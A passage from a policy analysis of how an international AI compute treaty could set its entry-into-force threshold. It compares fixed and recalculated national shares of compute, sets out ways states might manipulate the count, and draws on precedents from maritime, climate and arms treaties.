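Other estimates of the trade use different units. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips in 2024 and 2025. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips that reached China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. An H100 draws 700 watts and a data centre needs roughly twice its chips' power, so if that figure covers whole data centres, it corresponds to about 1.1 million H100s. That is within Epoch AI's range, though the gigawatt estimate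 covers a period that runs almost a year longer.

With a world total of 20 million, Epoch AI's range puts China's share of world compute between 8 and 15 per cent, or just under 7 per cent without the smuggled chips. Manufacturers sold these chips legally to someone, so the world total already includes them. Removing them from China's share would add them to another country's, probably that of the last country in the sales records.

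Customs records can disagree about which country servers are in. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Most of those servers would be in Malaysia according to its records, but in China according to China's. A treaty that relied on customs data would have to specify which country's records to use.

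National statistics may leave out smuggled chips. According to Tao, figures released at a Chinese industry conference put the country's capacity at 788 exaflops in June 2025, or about 800,000 H100-equivalents. At the world growth rate, that would have reached about 1.25 million by the end of the year. Epoch AI's figures imply about 1.3 million without smuggled chips and 2 million with them. The 1.25 million and 1.3 million figures could be close by chance, but Chinese companies have a reason not to report smuggled chips, because doing so could expose their suppliers to prosecution in the United States.

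Chips can be difficult to assign to a country even when their location is known. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to allow them into mainland China. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so the stockpile equals 3 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025. A treaty would have to specify whether these chips count for China, as with Hong Kong's ships, and whether stored chips count at all.

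American policymakers are increasingly interested in location verification, which lets regulators check where a chip is. It is meant for enforcing export controls, but it would also help in calculating national shares. Since three fifths of the world's compute is less than a year old at any time, checking every new chip would cover most of the total within a year.

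## How states could use a changing denominator to speed or delay entry into force

If a compute treaty used updated shares and took a year to enter into force, then at the current growth rate about three fifths of the compute counted in those shares would come from chips that companies installed after governments had signed. Governments could speed or delay entry into force by timing a deposit, disclosing or withholding data, getting compute moved to another country, or having more of it built, listed here in rough order of cost.

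### How much compute it takes to block a treaty

Let C be the compute of the ratifying states, O the compute of all other states (the outsiders) and T the threshold. The ratifiers meet the threshold when C ÷ (C + O) is at least T. Solving for O, the outsiders block the treaty when

O > C × (1 − T) ÷ T

Suppose that a treaty enters into force once its ratifiers hold 80 per cent of the world's compute, and that the United States and China ratify it. Epoch AI estimates that they hold 82 per cent and everyone else holds 18. If the two countries' stock stays constant, the others can block the treaty by raising theirs from 18 to just over 82 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 20.5 per cent of today's total. The world stock was roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so they would need to add a little over 500,000.

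If everyone's compute grows 2.5-fold in a year, the outsiders reach 45 units and the blocking level rises to 51.25, leaving them 6.25 units short. The proportions are unchanged, so the outsiders still have to outgrow the ratifiers by 14 per cent, for example by growing 2.85-fold while the ratifiers grow 2.5-fold.

The ratifiers hold 82 units of compute and need 80, so they have a surplus of two. How much this surplus protects them depends on whose compute changes. The table shows the changes that would block the treaty's entry into force, and the changes that would bring it into force if the ratifiers instead held 78 units and the outsiders 22.

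| Change, in units | Blocks a group with 82 | Completes a group with 78 |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' compute | rises by more than 2.5 | falls by 2.5 |
| Ratifiers' compute | falls by more than 10 | rises by 10 |
| Compute moved between the two | more than 2 out | 2 in |

The ratifiers' compute appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so part of any change in it cancels out, while the outsiders' compute appears only in the denominator. At a threshold of 80 per cent, the ratifiers have to add four units to offset one unit added outside. For a threshold T, the ratio is T ÷ (1 − T), which is 1.5 at 60 per cent and less than one below 50 per cent. Under the ballast water treaty's 35 per cent threshold, a new ship on a ratifying state's register offset almost two of the same size elsewhere. High thresholds therefore favour states that want to block entry into force. If the threshold in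 the example were 70 per cent, the outsiders would need 35.1 units to block it, nearly twice what they have.

### Timing a deposit

A government gives up almost nothing by waiting to deposit its instrument of ratification. Under the invented growth rates in the earlier projection, the combined American and Chinese share falls from 82 to 80 per cent in about five months. The two countries can meet the threshold by themselves if both deposit before then, but if China waits six months, a third country has to join. Meanwhile, China could publicly support the treaty and attribute the delay to its legislature.

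When the ratifiers' share is falling, the change benefits a government that wants delay without the blame, and third countries, which can now ask for something in return for ratifying. When the share is rising, waiting helps the treaty enter into force. The American share is rising slowly on the latest delivery figures, so a group that included the United States might reach a threshold by waiting.

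States could also time their deposits around the release of new data. IMO seems to have added each new state's tonnage to the last published total until the next December figures arrived. A group that expected its share to fall in the next data set could deposit before its release. The HNS protocol's yearly reports caused a delay in 2026, though nothing suggests that the four states that deposited in April intended it.

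With fixed shares, China's weight is the same in month six as in month one, so waiting cannot change whether the group reaches the threshold. Waiting can still delay entry into force. Russia delayed the Kyoto Protocol, which used fixed weights, for almost two years.

Economists have asked whether a state in Russia's position should delay ratification at all. *On a Class of Threshold Public Goods Games With Applications to Voting* (Bolle 2014) defines a player as irreplaceable if no group can reach the threshold without it. In Bolle's model, an irreplaceable player that would gain from the project does best to contribute outright, provided it gets its contribution back if the group falls short. Ratification is similar to a refundable contribution, because the treaty's obligations start only if it enters into force. An irreplaceable state that would benefit from a treaty therefore has little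 reason to delay, unless it can extract concessions. Bolle's model excludes that possibility, because its players choose simultaneously and cannot bargain as Russia could.

### Disclosing or withholding data

Most figures for national compute are estimates, so an announcement can change a state's weight even if no chips move. In the example, outsiders would block the treaty if they revealed more than 2.5 units that the depositary had missed. If the depositary counts only what states report, an outsider that reports nothing is left out of the denominator, which raises the ratifiers' share. Ukraine's late report kept it out of Kyoto's table in this way. If the depositary instead fills gaps with outside estimates, not reporting has no effect.

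A state that has ratified can also delay a treaty by understating its compute. In the table, if the missing chips also disappear from the world total, the ratifiers have to leave out more than ten units to cause a delay, which is more than all of China's compute. If the depositary instead credits the chips to a state outside the treaty, just over two units are enough.

Smuggled chips could fall into the second category. If China's statistics omit the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's median estimate, and customs records place them in other countries, China would have 6.7 units instead of 10, and the two ratifiers together would have 78.7. The treaty would then stay out of force even though China had ratified it, whether or not the Chinese government intended this.

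If states had to submit resource data with their instruments of ratification or accession, as the HNS protocol requires, any omission from that data would be a formal misstatement. The duty would not apply to states that have not joined, and when the threshold is high, a unit added to or left out of their figures changes the qualifying share more than a unit in the figures of states that have joined.

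Fixing the reference date stops states from changing the denominator only if the treaty also fixes the version of the data. If a clause referred only to "compute on 31 December 2026", a government could announce in 2028 that it had owned more chips in 2026 than anyone had thought, and so change the denominator. The Kyoto Protocol prevented this by counting only figures that states had communicated by the day of adoption.

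### Moving compute to another country

Moving a chip out of a ratifying state lowers the numerator and leaves the world total unchanged, so blocking the treaty this way takes only two units, compared with 2.5 units of new capacity built outside the ratifying states.

If compute everywhere grows 2.5-fold over the next year, the United States and China will add 123 units and end with a surplus of five. Companies could eliminate that surplus without dismantling any data centre by sending about 4 per cent of the new chips to sites in other countries. American cloud companies already build many data centres abroad, where electricity may be cheaper or permits quicker. Their decisions about where to build could determine whether the treaty enters into force, even if nobody at the companies had considered the treaty.

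If companies move data centres to a state that has not ratified, its government gains weight and perhaps a veto over entry into force. A company that opposed the treaty might gain too. Shipowners hoped for a similar gain when they lobbied governments over the ballast water rules, though an industry that can delay a treaty by lobbying does not need to move its equipment. To speed entry into force, ratifiers could offer subsidies or faster grid connections to attract data centres from states that have not ratified.

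How easily the weights can be shifted depends on how the treaty assigns chips to countries. If chips count for their owner's country, putting them in Malaysia changes nothing, but selling them to a foreign subsidiary might. If they count for their user's country, a company can change the weights by signing or ending a lease. The weights are most expensive to shift if chips count by location, because someone has to ship hardware or redirect deliveries. If shares are fixed, moves made after the reference date have no effect under any of these rules.

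### Building more

Building new data centres is the most expensive way to speed or delay entry into force. If the world stock reaches 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, 2.5 units, or 2.5 percent of that stock, will be 1.25 million H100-equivalents. At $10,000 each, a low figure chosen only for illustration, the chips alone would cost $12.5 billion.

That is a lot of money to spend on delaying a treaty, but not large by the industry's standards. Broadcom shipped more compute than that for Google in a single quarter of 2026. One large order by a company outside the ratifying states could raise the non-ratifying states' share above the blocking level.

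Ratifiers would find it hard to respond by building more compute, because they would have to install 5 million H100-equivalents to offset 1.25 million installed by states outside the treaty. If the United States were a ratifier, it could respond at less expense by refusing export licences for chips, which would keep the denominator down. If it stayed outside, it could refuse licences to slow the ratifiers' growth. An updated share would therefore give whichever government controls the supply of chips influence over entry into force beyond the weight of its own compute.

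Under updated shares, a ratifier that complied early by slowing its data centre construction would lose weight if other states kept building, much as Germany would have lost weight under an updated Kyoto rule. Under fixed shares, changes in construction after the reference date do not affect any state's weight.

### Fixed shares and the race before the reference date

Fixing shares prevents manipulation only after the reference date. If governments sign a treaty in January that bases shares on compute the following January, and the stock of compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, three fifths of the compute counted will come from chips installed after the signing. Before the reference date, governments could speed up deliveries, count chips still in storage or report generous estimates. If the reference date is before the signing, governments can no longer add chips to raise their shares,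 though they may still disagree about how much compute they had.

The economics of pollution permits offers a close parallel. Under many trading schemes, governments give firms free permits in proportion to past emissions. Sterner and Muller (2007), in *Output and abatement effects of allocation readjustment in permit trade*, compared a base year that stays fixed for the life of the scheme (grandfathering) with a base period that moves forward (updating). Under updating, a firm that emits a tonne this year has to use one permit but receives more permits next year. Its net cost per tonne is

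p(now) − α × p(next year) ÷ (1 + r)

where p is the permit price, α the number of permits it will receive per tonne emitted and r the interest rate. If the price is 10 euros in both years, α is 0.9 and r is 5 per cent, the net cost is only 1.43 euros. If the price is expected to rise to 12 euros, the net cost falls slightly below zero, and the firm has no reason to cut emissions at all. With a fixed past year, it pays the full 10 euros.

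Sterner and Muller also argue that if firms come to expect grandfathering for every new environmental problem, they will pollute more beforehand to secure a good baseline. They cite plans for eleven new coal-fired power plants in Texas as an apparent case of this. If every AI agreement measured compute at the end of the year before adoption, AI companies and governments could come to expect it too, and states would have a reason to inflate their figures before negotiations opened.

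Experience with European permits also suggests that governments set generous figures when doing so benefits their industries. In the first phase of the European Union's emissions trading scheme, several member states let the covered sectors increase emissions by 10 or 20 per cent. The permit price fell from about 30 euros to 10 when national inventories published in April 2006 showed how generous these allocations were.

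The harm from updating depends partly on what else is fixed. Lange and Böhringer (2003), in *On the Design of Optimal Grandfathering Schemes for Emission Allowances*, found that in a closed trading system, where the total number of permits is fixed and their price adjusts, an efficient rule can give out permits in proportion to earlier emissions, plus an amount that firms cannot influence. Shares of compute are similarly constrained because they always add up to 100 per cent. If every state inflated its compute by a fifth, no share would change, but every state would have spent money for no gain. In practice, some states could inflate their compute much more than others, which would change the shares.

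The comparison with permits exaggerates the danger in one respect. A permit is worth money to any firm, whereas extra weight in a trigger is useful only if it decides whether the treaty enters into force, and it has no use after that. That would change if the same reference figure also set each state's limit, as 1990 emissions did for most countries under Kyoto. Each additional chip would then permanently raise a state's allowance, and states would have a strong incentive to race to acquire chips before a future reference date.

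### Why states accept thresholds they may not help to meet

States negotiate the threshold before they decide whether to join, and some will already expect to stay out. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, modelled this as a three-stage game. Countries first choose the minimum number of members, then decide whether to sign, and finally choose their policies, such as how much to pollute. In the model, only some of the countries join the treaty, and the minimum is binding, meaning that the members only just reach it. Countries that do not intend to sign may still agree to the minimum.

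A binding minimum works because the treaty collapses if any member leaves, so a member that left would lose the benefit of the others' restraint. Without a minimum, each member could leave and still enjoy most of that benefit. Countries that never meant to join also gain from a treaty that others sustain, so they have no reason to oppose the minimum.

Weikard, Wangler and Freytag (2014), in *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, extended the analysis to countries that differ from one another. Requiring every country to join would be efficient, but they found equilibria in which the rule lets at least one country stay out and benefit. This can happen when a country has bargaining power over the rule. In a compute treaty, countries would bargain over the percentage, the reference date, and whether to count compute by location or ownership, since each affects which countries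 can stay out without blocking entry into force.

In these models the minimum does not change once countries start deciding whether to join. With an updated denominator it can change, because outsiders can alter the amount of compute that the members need. Drafters want a threshold that the expected members only just reach, to discourage free riding, but they also want a surplus to withstand growth elsewhere. With a surplus, a member with a small share can leave and the remaining members will still meet the threshold. In the example, any state with two units or less could do so. With fixed shares, drafters can set a tight threshold without the risk that a new data centre in a third country will push the members below it.

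Updated shares also add uncertainty. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) describes minimum participation rules as a way to deal with doubts about whether other states will cooperate, but under updated shares a government deciding whether to ratify also has to guess about other countries' construction plans.

### Withdrawing a ratification

A state can also withdraw its instrument before the conditions for entry into force are met. Under the practice described in the United Nations summary, the instrument then no longer counts, so a ratifier with a large share can lower the total by withdrawing. If China withdrew in the example, the ratifiers' combined share would fall from 82 to 72 per cent, and China could deposit again when it chose.

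States have had other motives in the recorded cases of withdrawal. In 1952 Greece withdrew its acceptance of the convention that founded IMO, and in 1958 it accepted the convention again with a reservation, which a state may make only when it deposits its instrument. Spain did much the same with a 1956 customs convention on private aircraft and pleasure boats. Italy and Luxembourg withdrew their ratifications of the 1995 Fish Stocks Agreement and ratified again in 2003 together with other members of the European Union, according to The Trench's *Palestine's withdrawal of its instrument of accession to the CWC (Part 2)*. The same article describes an unexplained case in which Palestine acceded to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which had long been in force, and withdrew its instrument ten days later.

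In 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification of the test-ban treaty, which shows that a large power will take this step for political reasons. The withdrawal did not affect the date of entry into force, because eight other required states had not ratified. Fixed shares do not protect against this, because a state that withdraws its ratification removes its whole share from the ratified total. Drafters would have to forbid withdrawing a ratification in the text or provide that the threshold, once met, stays met.

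### What Article 18 forbids

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose before it enters into force, unless the state has made clear that it will not join. A state that has ratified has the same obligation, but only if entry into force is not unduly delayed. A successful campaign to block the treaty could therefore release states that had ratified from this obligation, while those that had only signed remained bound.

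The rule is part of customary law, so it also covers states outside the Vienna Convention. It would restrict any of the four levers only if using that lever amounted to defeating a treaty. Rydberg (2024), in *Deciphering Interim Obligations under Articles 18 and 25 of the Vienna Convention*, explains that the threshold for this is high but not precisely defined. A state need not comply with a treaty's provisions before they take effect. The closest example, from a draft convention that a Harvard research group prepared in 1935, is a state that agrees to demilitarise a frontier zone and then increases its armaments there while ratification is pending.

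If a compute treaty capped each country's total and a signatory tripled its data centres before the cap applied, that would resemble the Harvard example. If the treaty restricted only large training runs, adding chips would not defeat it, since the restriction could apply equally well to the larger stock. Delaying a deposit would not breach Article 18 either, because signing does not oblige a state to ratify. States that never signed have no duty under Article 18, and in the example their building matters most.

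Klabbers argues in *How to defeat a treaty's object and purpose pending entry into force* that the traditional rule works for treaties that resemble contracts but is insufficient for those that set general norms. An agreement between the United States and China on equal limits would be closer to a contract, and common safety standards for all countries would be closer to a norm. Enforcement is weak even for treaties that resemble contracts. According to Rydberg, no court or tribunal has ever found a violation of Article 18 itself.

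A signatory can also release itself from the legal obligations of signing by giving notice. The United States wrote to the Secretary-General in 2002 that it would not join the International Criminal Court, and in 2019 that it would not join the Arms Trade Treaty. Both times it said that its signature no longer created legal obligations. It never sent such a notice about Kyoto, though officials insisted that their statements had made the position clear.

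Provisional application gives signatories firmer obligations, since the provisions they choose to apply are binding and enforceable. The Arms Trade Treaty, for instance, lets a state apply the treaty's two central articles on arms exports before the treaty binds that state. Signatories to a compute treaty could provisionally apply only the reporting rules, which would give the depositary data from states that had not yet ratified. Each of these states could still end provisional application by giving notice that it did not intend to join.

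### Would governments use these levers?

An outsider has reason to use the denominator to delay a treaty only if it gains from blocking it. If the treaty only restrains its members, outsiders benefit when it enters into force, because their companies face less competition and they share in any improvement in safety. Models of free riding depend on this benefit. Outsiders would want to block a treaty that hurt them, for example by cutting off the supply of chips to non-members. The Montreal Protocol had a similar provision, which banned imports of CFCs from countries that stayed out.

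States that want to delay entry into force usually have easier ways to do so than increasing the denominator. *Distributional Conflict Between Powerful States and International Treaty Ratification* argues that powerful states that prefer the status quo should discourage third parties from ratifying. In the example, persuading any ratifier with more than two units to wait is as effective as building 2.5 units elsewhere, and needs no electricity. The International Chamber of Shipping took this approach when it campaigned against early ratification of the ballast water treaty, and the results are at least visible in statements from the time. A state with more than 20 per cent of the world's compute, such as the United States, can block an 80 per cent threshold on its own by not ratifying.

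Building compute solely to affect a trigger would therefore make little sense. Companies build data centres to sell AI services, and governments support them for economic and security reasons that matter more than a treaty's start date. States would more plausibly be tempted by easier steps, such as releasing a favourable estimate just before a count or delaying a ratification bill until new data arrive.

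However, commercial decisions can change the denominator in the same way, even if no one intends to affect entry into force. In the example, non-ratifying states that together outgrew the ratifiers by 15 per cent in an ordinary year would block the treaty. Other governments could not tell whether this was deliberate, since the non-ratifying states could always say that their companies were meeting customer demand.

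The clear cases of coordinated deposits were attempts to speed up entry into force, by European states for the Montreal Protocol in December 1988 and by many governments for the Paris Agreement in 2016. Both treaties had fixed shares, so the timing of deposits affected the date of entry into force but not any state's share. The ballast water treaty's shares did change, but there is no sign that any government timed its deposit around the tonnage figures. This is weak evidence that governments chose not to, because a government can blame its parliament for a tactical delay, and the totals were within a few hundredths of a percentage point of the threshold only briefly.

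## Fixed, updated and mixed rules compared for an AI agreement

Nobody seems to have published an AI treaty whose entry into force depends on how much compute the ratifying states hold. The existing drafts either require a small number of ratifications or have no entry-into-force clause, so the choice between fixed and updated shares is still open.

### What the drafts provide

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on AI systems that take more than 10²⁴ operations to train. Article XIII brings the treaty into force 60 days after the second state deposits its instrument. Any two states could therefore bring it into force, even if neither had any AI chips, and the ban would not bind the United States or China until they ratified. If those two ratified first, the treaty would cover about 82 per cent of the world's compute when it entered into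 force.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. Its closing articles cover revision, withdrawal and duration but contain no entry-into-force clause, although several deadlines run from entry into force, such as the 120 days states would have to submit a register of their larger chip clusters. MIRI's *Summary* describes all fifteen articles and mentions no condition for entry into force. A web version from If Anyone Builds It, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has a governing council of fifteen states instead of two, but its closing articles also contain no entry-into-force clause.

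Without an entry-into-force clause, the default in the Vienna Convention applies, and all the negotiating states must consent to be bound. That would suit a treaty that only the United States and China had negotiated. If twenty states negotiated it, any one of them could keep it from entering into force.

Both proposals account for changes in computing only in their limits on training. Miotti's treaty has a yearly conference in Geneva to review the limits. Under MIRI's draft, a technical body can change them unless the United States or China objects, and its director-general can make urgent changes for thirty days. The limits have to change because algorithms improve, so the compute needed for a given capability falls each year to about a third of what it was. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found that periodic revision is common in such proposals.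 These procedures can't update an entry-into-force trigger, since the conference and the technical body exist only once the treaty is in force.

Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals made since 2023 and described no entry-into-force trigger weighted by compute. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals and doesn't mention one either, though it covers only verification and enforcement. The gap is not surprising, since Villalobos and Maas observe in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that most proposals for new AI institutions omit a detailed analysis of treaty design.

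The closest analogue is a voting scheme in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers AI chips with built-in rules that states could update by supermajority, with more votes for some states than for others. The paper argues that each major state would want enough votes to block an update alone, because the others could otherwise adopt rules aimed at it. Governments would probably want the same power over a treaty's entry into force. An 80 per cent threshold would give a veto to the United States, which has 72 per cent of compute, but not to China, which has 10 per cent. The United States and half of the compute outside the two countries would reach 81 per cent. China would have a veto only if the threshold exceeded 90 per cent.

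Governments have adopted one binding treaty devoted to AI, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it uses an unweighted count of ratifications. According to the Council of Europe, it enters into force about three months after five ratifications, including three from the organisation's members. It opened for signature in September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but by October 2026 only the European Union had ratified. Since the Union is not a member of the Council of Europe, three of the four missing ratifications must come from members.

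### One treaty under six rules

Suppose governments sign a compute treaty today with a threshold of 80 per cent, and compute then grows at the invented rates used earlier: 2.5-fold a year in the United States, 3-fold in China and 3.5-fold everywhere else. The United States deposits its instrument after one year and China after two. After three years, a group of states with half of the compute outside those two countries joins, and the rest never do. The depositary tests the threshold at each deposit.

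The table shows the share that each rule credits to the ratifiers and the share they actually hold on the day they meet the condition. Two of the six rules have two versions.

| Rule | Credited after China joins (year 2), % | Credited after the group joins (year 3), % | Condition met | Actual share that day, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot at signature | 82.0 | 91.0 | Year 2 | 71.0 |
| Yearly recalculation | 71.0 | 82.2 | Year 3 | 82.2 |
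| Each state's share locked at its deposit | 77.8 | 95.6 | Year 3 | 82.2 |
| Average share over the last three yearly figures | 76.6 | 85.4 | Year 3 | 82.2 |
| Highest share in the last three yearly figures | 83.8 | 96.2 | Year 2 | 71.0 |
| Snapshot that expires after 18 months, replaced by year-1 data | 76.9 | 88.5 | Year 3 | 82.2 |
| Fixed amount, 80 per cent of the total at signature | already met | already met | Year 1 | 65.9 |
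| Named list (United States and China) | met | met | Year 2 | 71.0 |

Under the snapshot, the treaty enters into force when China joins, because the two powers still count for the 82 per cent they held at signature, although their share has fallen to 71 per cent. Under recalculation, it enters into force a year later, when the ratifiers actually hold more than 80 per cent.

If each state's share is locked when it deposits its instrument, the total combines percentages from different years and need not equal 100. If every remaining state joined in year 3, the total would be 113.4 per cent. If instead the smaller states all joined at signature, China a year later and the United States after four years, the total would be only 73.5 per cent even though every state had ratified. The treaty could then enter into force only if some states withdrew their instruments and deposited them again at a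 higher share.

The three-year average runs about a year behind the actual figures. The effect of a maximum, such as the Hong Kong Convention's, depends on whether it is applied to amounts or shares. Compute has only grown, so each state's highest amount is its latest, and a maximum of amounts gives the same result as recalculation. A maximum of shares favours early entry into force even more than the snapshot does, because it credits the United States with the 72 per cent it held at signature and China with its larger year-2 share.

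The expiring snapshot works like the GATT's two columns, except that the date of the switch is known. China deposits its ratification six months too late for the original table to apply. Had it done so before the switch, the treaty would have entered into force on the old shares. The expiry date therefore gives states close to the threshold a deadline.

The fixed amount fails badly here because the United States alone has more than twice the required compute after a year and meets the condition by itself. A minimum number of ratifications would prevent one state from bringing the treaty into force alone, but it would not ensure that the treaty covered much of the world's compute. Drafters could instead set the amount at 80 per cent of the total they expect in year 2. If they assumed that compute would grow 2.5-fold each year, they would require five times the world's compute at signature,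 and the United States and China would just exceed that when China joined. But if compute only doubled each year, the whole world would have four times the original total in year 2, and the treaty could not enter into force then even if every state ratified.

A treaty that lists the states that must ratify it doesn't require anyone to calculate shares. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which MIRI modelled parts of its draft, required ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and forty other states. An AI treaty could combine a list with a share, for instance by requiring that the ratifying states include the United States and China and together hold 80 per cent of compute. This would give China a veto, which the percentage alone does not.

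These results assume that the two powers lose share, but the latest delivery figures for the United States suggest otherwise. If the world total instead grew 2.5-fold a year, the United States kept receiving 78 per cent of new compute, and Chinese capacity grew at the 40 per cent a year projected by the research firm IDC, the two would hold 80.2 per cent when China joined in year 2. Recalculation would also bring the treaty into force that year, but by a margin much smaller than the error in any estimate of national compute. A year later their share would be back below the threshold, at 79.4 per cent.

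### How the rules compare

| Rule | Certainty of date | Match with actual compute | Openness to manipulation | Data needed | States that grow late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot at signature | High: only deposits matter | Worsens every year | Only before the reference date | One agreed table | Keep their old, small weight |
| Yearly recalculation | Low: the goal can recede | Close, on the day | Until states meet the condition | Yearly figures for every state | Gain full weight, perhaps a veto |
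| Share locked at deposit | Medium: credited shares cannot fall | Depends on the order of deposits | States choose when to lock their own weight | A world total at each deposit | Gain weight by waiting |
| Three-year average | Medium: moves slowly | About a year behind | A late change counts for a third | Three years of figures for every state | Gain weight a year late |
| Expiring snapshot | High between switches | Improves at each switch | Before each reference date | A new table for each switch | Gain weight at the switch |
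| Fixed amount | Low: depends on growth | Poor unless the forecast is right | Ratifiers can build their way there | Ratifiers' figures only | Can help, but cannot block by building |
| Named list | Depends on the named states | Not measured | Only by withholding ratification | None | No weight unless named |

None of the share-based rules limits the total amount of compute outside the treaty. In year 3 the states that never join have 18 per cent of the world's compute, which is almost four times the whole world's compute at signature. For a treaty meant to prevent any dangerous training run, the absolute amount matters more than the percentage. MIRI's draft makes a similar argument that the risk from unmonitored chips depends on their absolute number, not just their proportion. A cap on outside compute would address this, but outsiders could exceed it by building more, so they could block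 entry into force even more easily than under a recalculated share.

Incomplete data are the main practical obstacle to recalculating shares. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million, about 17 per cent, belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers the sites of only 15 per cent of the chips. Customs records can give national totals without a list of sites, but a depositary checking a disputed total would know of few sites to visit. Satellites reliably detect only data centres above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100s.

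Better measurement depends on technology that is not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals rely on tools, such as compute meters built into chips, that do not yet exist "at governance grade". The register in MIRI's draft would list the location, type and quantity of chips in every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, and states would update it at least every 90 days. But they would first submit it four months after entry into force, so it could not be used to decide when the agreement takes effect.

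Climate negotiators solved this problem with two treaties. The 1992 framework convention collected national reports, and the Kyoto Protocol took its table from them. Villalobos and Maas recommend a framework convention for AI that starts with general duties, plus specific obligations where states already agree, and leaves detailed protocols for later. If those early obligations included reporting compute, and the convention entered into force once a set number of states had ratified it, a later protocol could base a weighted entry-into-force rule on the reports. MIRI's staged plan could serve the same purpose, because the United States and China would confidentially exchange data-centre locations and capacities before negotiating limits.

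### A snapshot or a recalculated share

Under a snapshot, data centres built later cannot cancel out a ratification's contribution towards the threshold. Governments settle the figures once, while negotiators can still challenge each other's numbers, and a state that slows its construction early loses no weight. Drafters can also raise the threshold to allow for later changes in shares. At 85 per cent instead of 80, the snapshot in the test would have delayed entry into force until year 3, as recalculation does.

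A fixed table can only allow for changes its drafters foresee. A table based on the number of top supercomputers in 2019 would have given China, not the United States, the largest share. Drafters cannot count on quick ratification either, since the Council of Europe's convention still lacked four of the five ratifications it needed two years after it opened for signature. In the test, the smaller states hold almost 36 per cent of compute after three years but still count for 18 per cent. A treaty can then enter into force and bind its members while competitors much larger than they expected remain unbound.

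Recalculation is meant to prevent that. States accept limits on AI on the understanding that their main rivals accept them too. In its draft, MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. It also expects that without global enforcement, the next closest developer would undermine a US–Chinese agreement, probably within a couple of years. If coverage matters this much, the depositary should measure it with the newest data before the agreement binds anyone.

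But the measurement is accurate only on the day the ratifiers meet the threshold. In the test, they hold 82.2 per cent on that day and 78.6 per cent a year later, if growth continues at the same rates. Keeping coverage high would require a rule that applies after entry into force, like the HNS protocol's lower threshold for staying in force.

Recalculation could also delay the measure most likely to stop the ratifiers' share from falling. Under MIRI's draft, parties would deny AI chips and chip-making equipment to states outside the agreement. Between years 2 and 3 of the test, while the treaty still lacks enough ratifiers, the compute outside the two powers grows 3.5-fold. A ban in force from year 2 would have made that growth much harder. With such a ban, early entry into force at 71 per cent could produce better coverage in year 3 than a rule that requires 80 per cent.

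This works only if the ratifiers control the supply of chips, which compute shares do not measure. *How to Catch a GPU* explains that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and that three firms, two of them South Korean, make the high-bandwidth memory. The chip ban would need Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, but all three would have little weight in a trigger based on compute. A named list could include the Netherlands and South Korea. Taiwan probably could not deposit an instrument, because most governments do not recognise it as a state. MIRI suggests that it declare itself bound, as it has done with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A share-based rule would still have to specify whether chips in Taiwan then count in the numerator. If they counted only in the denominator, Taiwan's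 cooperation would not bring the treaty closer to its threshold.

### Clauses that support the rule

A **data cut-off** fixes which figures the depositary uses at each deposit. For example, the treaty could use data for the latest quarter that ended at least 90 days earlier and ignore corrections filed after the deposit. A government would then know the count before it ratified, and nobody could change the result with a last-minute announcement or delivery. The figures would be somewhat less accurate, because at 2.5-fold annual growth a fifth of the chips in use on any day are less than 90 days old. In the test, a cut-off of three to six months would credit the United States and China with between 72.6 and 74.1 per cent in year 2, when their actual share was 71.0 per cent.

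How the depositary counts a state that does not report can decide whether the treaty enters into force. Suppose that only the United States and China report in year 2. If the depositary counts the other states as zero, the two have 100 per cent of the total. If it carries forward the other states' figures from the previous year, as the climate secretariat did for Russia, the two have 89.6 per cent and the treaty enters into force by mistake. If it multiplies those old figures by 2.5 to allow for a year's growth, the two have 77.4 per cent, which is still too high, but the treaty correctly stays out of force.

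The treaty can follow the HNS protocol by requiring states that want to join to submit figures with their instruments. It should name an outside source of estimates and a growth adjustment for states that stay out.

A **verification period** gives the depositary time to check the figures and other states time to object. IMO needed twelve weeks to verify ship tonnage in 2015–16. Verifying chips would probably take longer, and the world's stock of chips would grow by almost a quarter in twelve weeks. The depositary should therefore check the figures for the cut-off date and exclude newer chips.

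It also only needs to establish whether the ratifiers are above the threshold. In year 3 of the test, the ratifiers' true share would fall below 80 per cent only if the estimate for the states outside were more than 13 per cent too low. The depositary could dismiss any objection too small to bring the share below 80 per cent. A time limit, after which the reported figures stand, would keep an opponent from prolonging the check.

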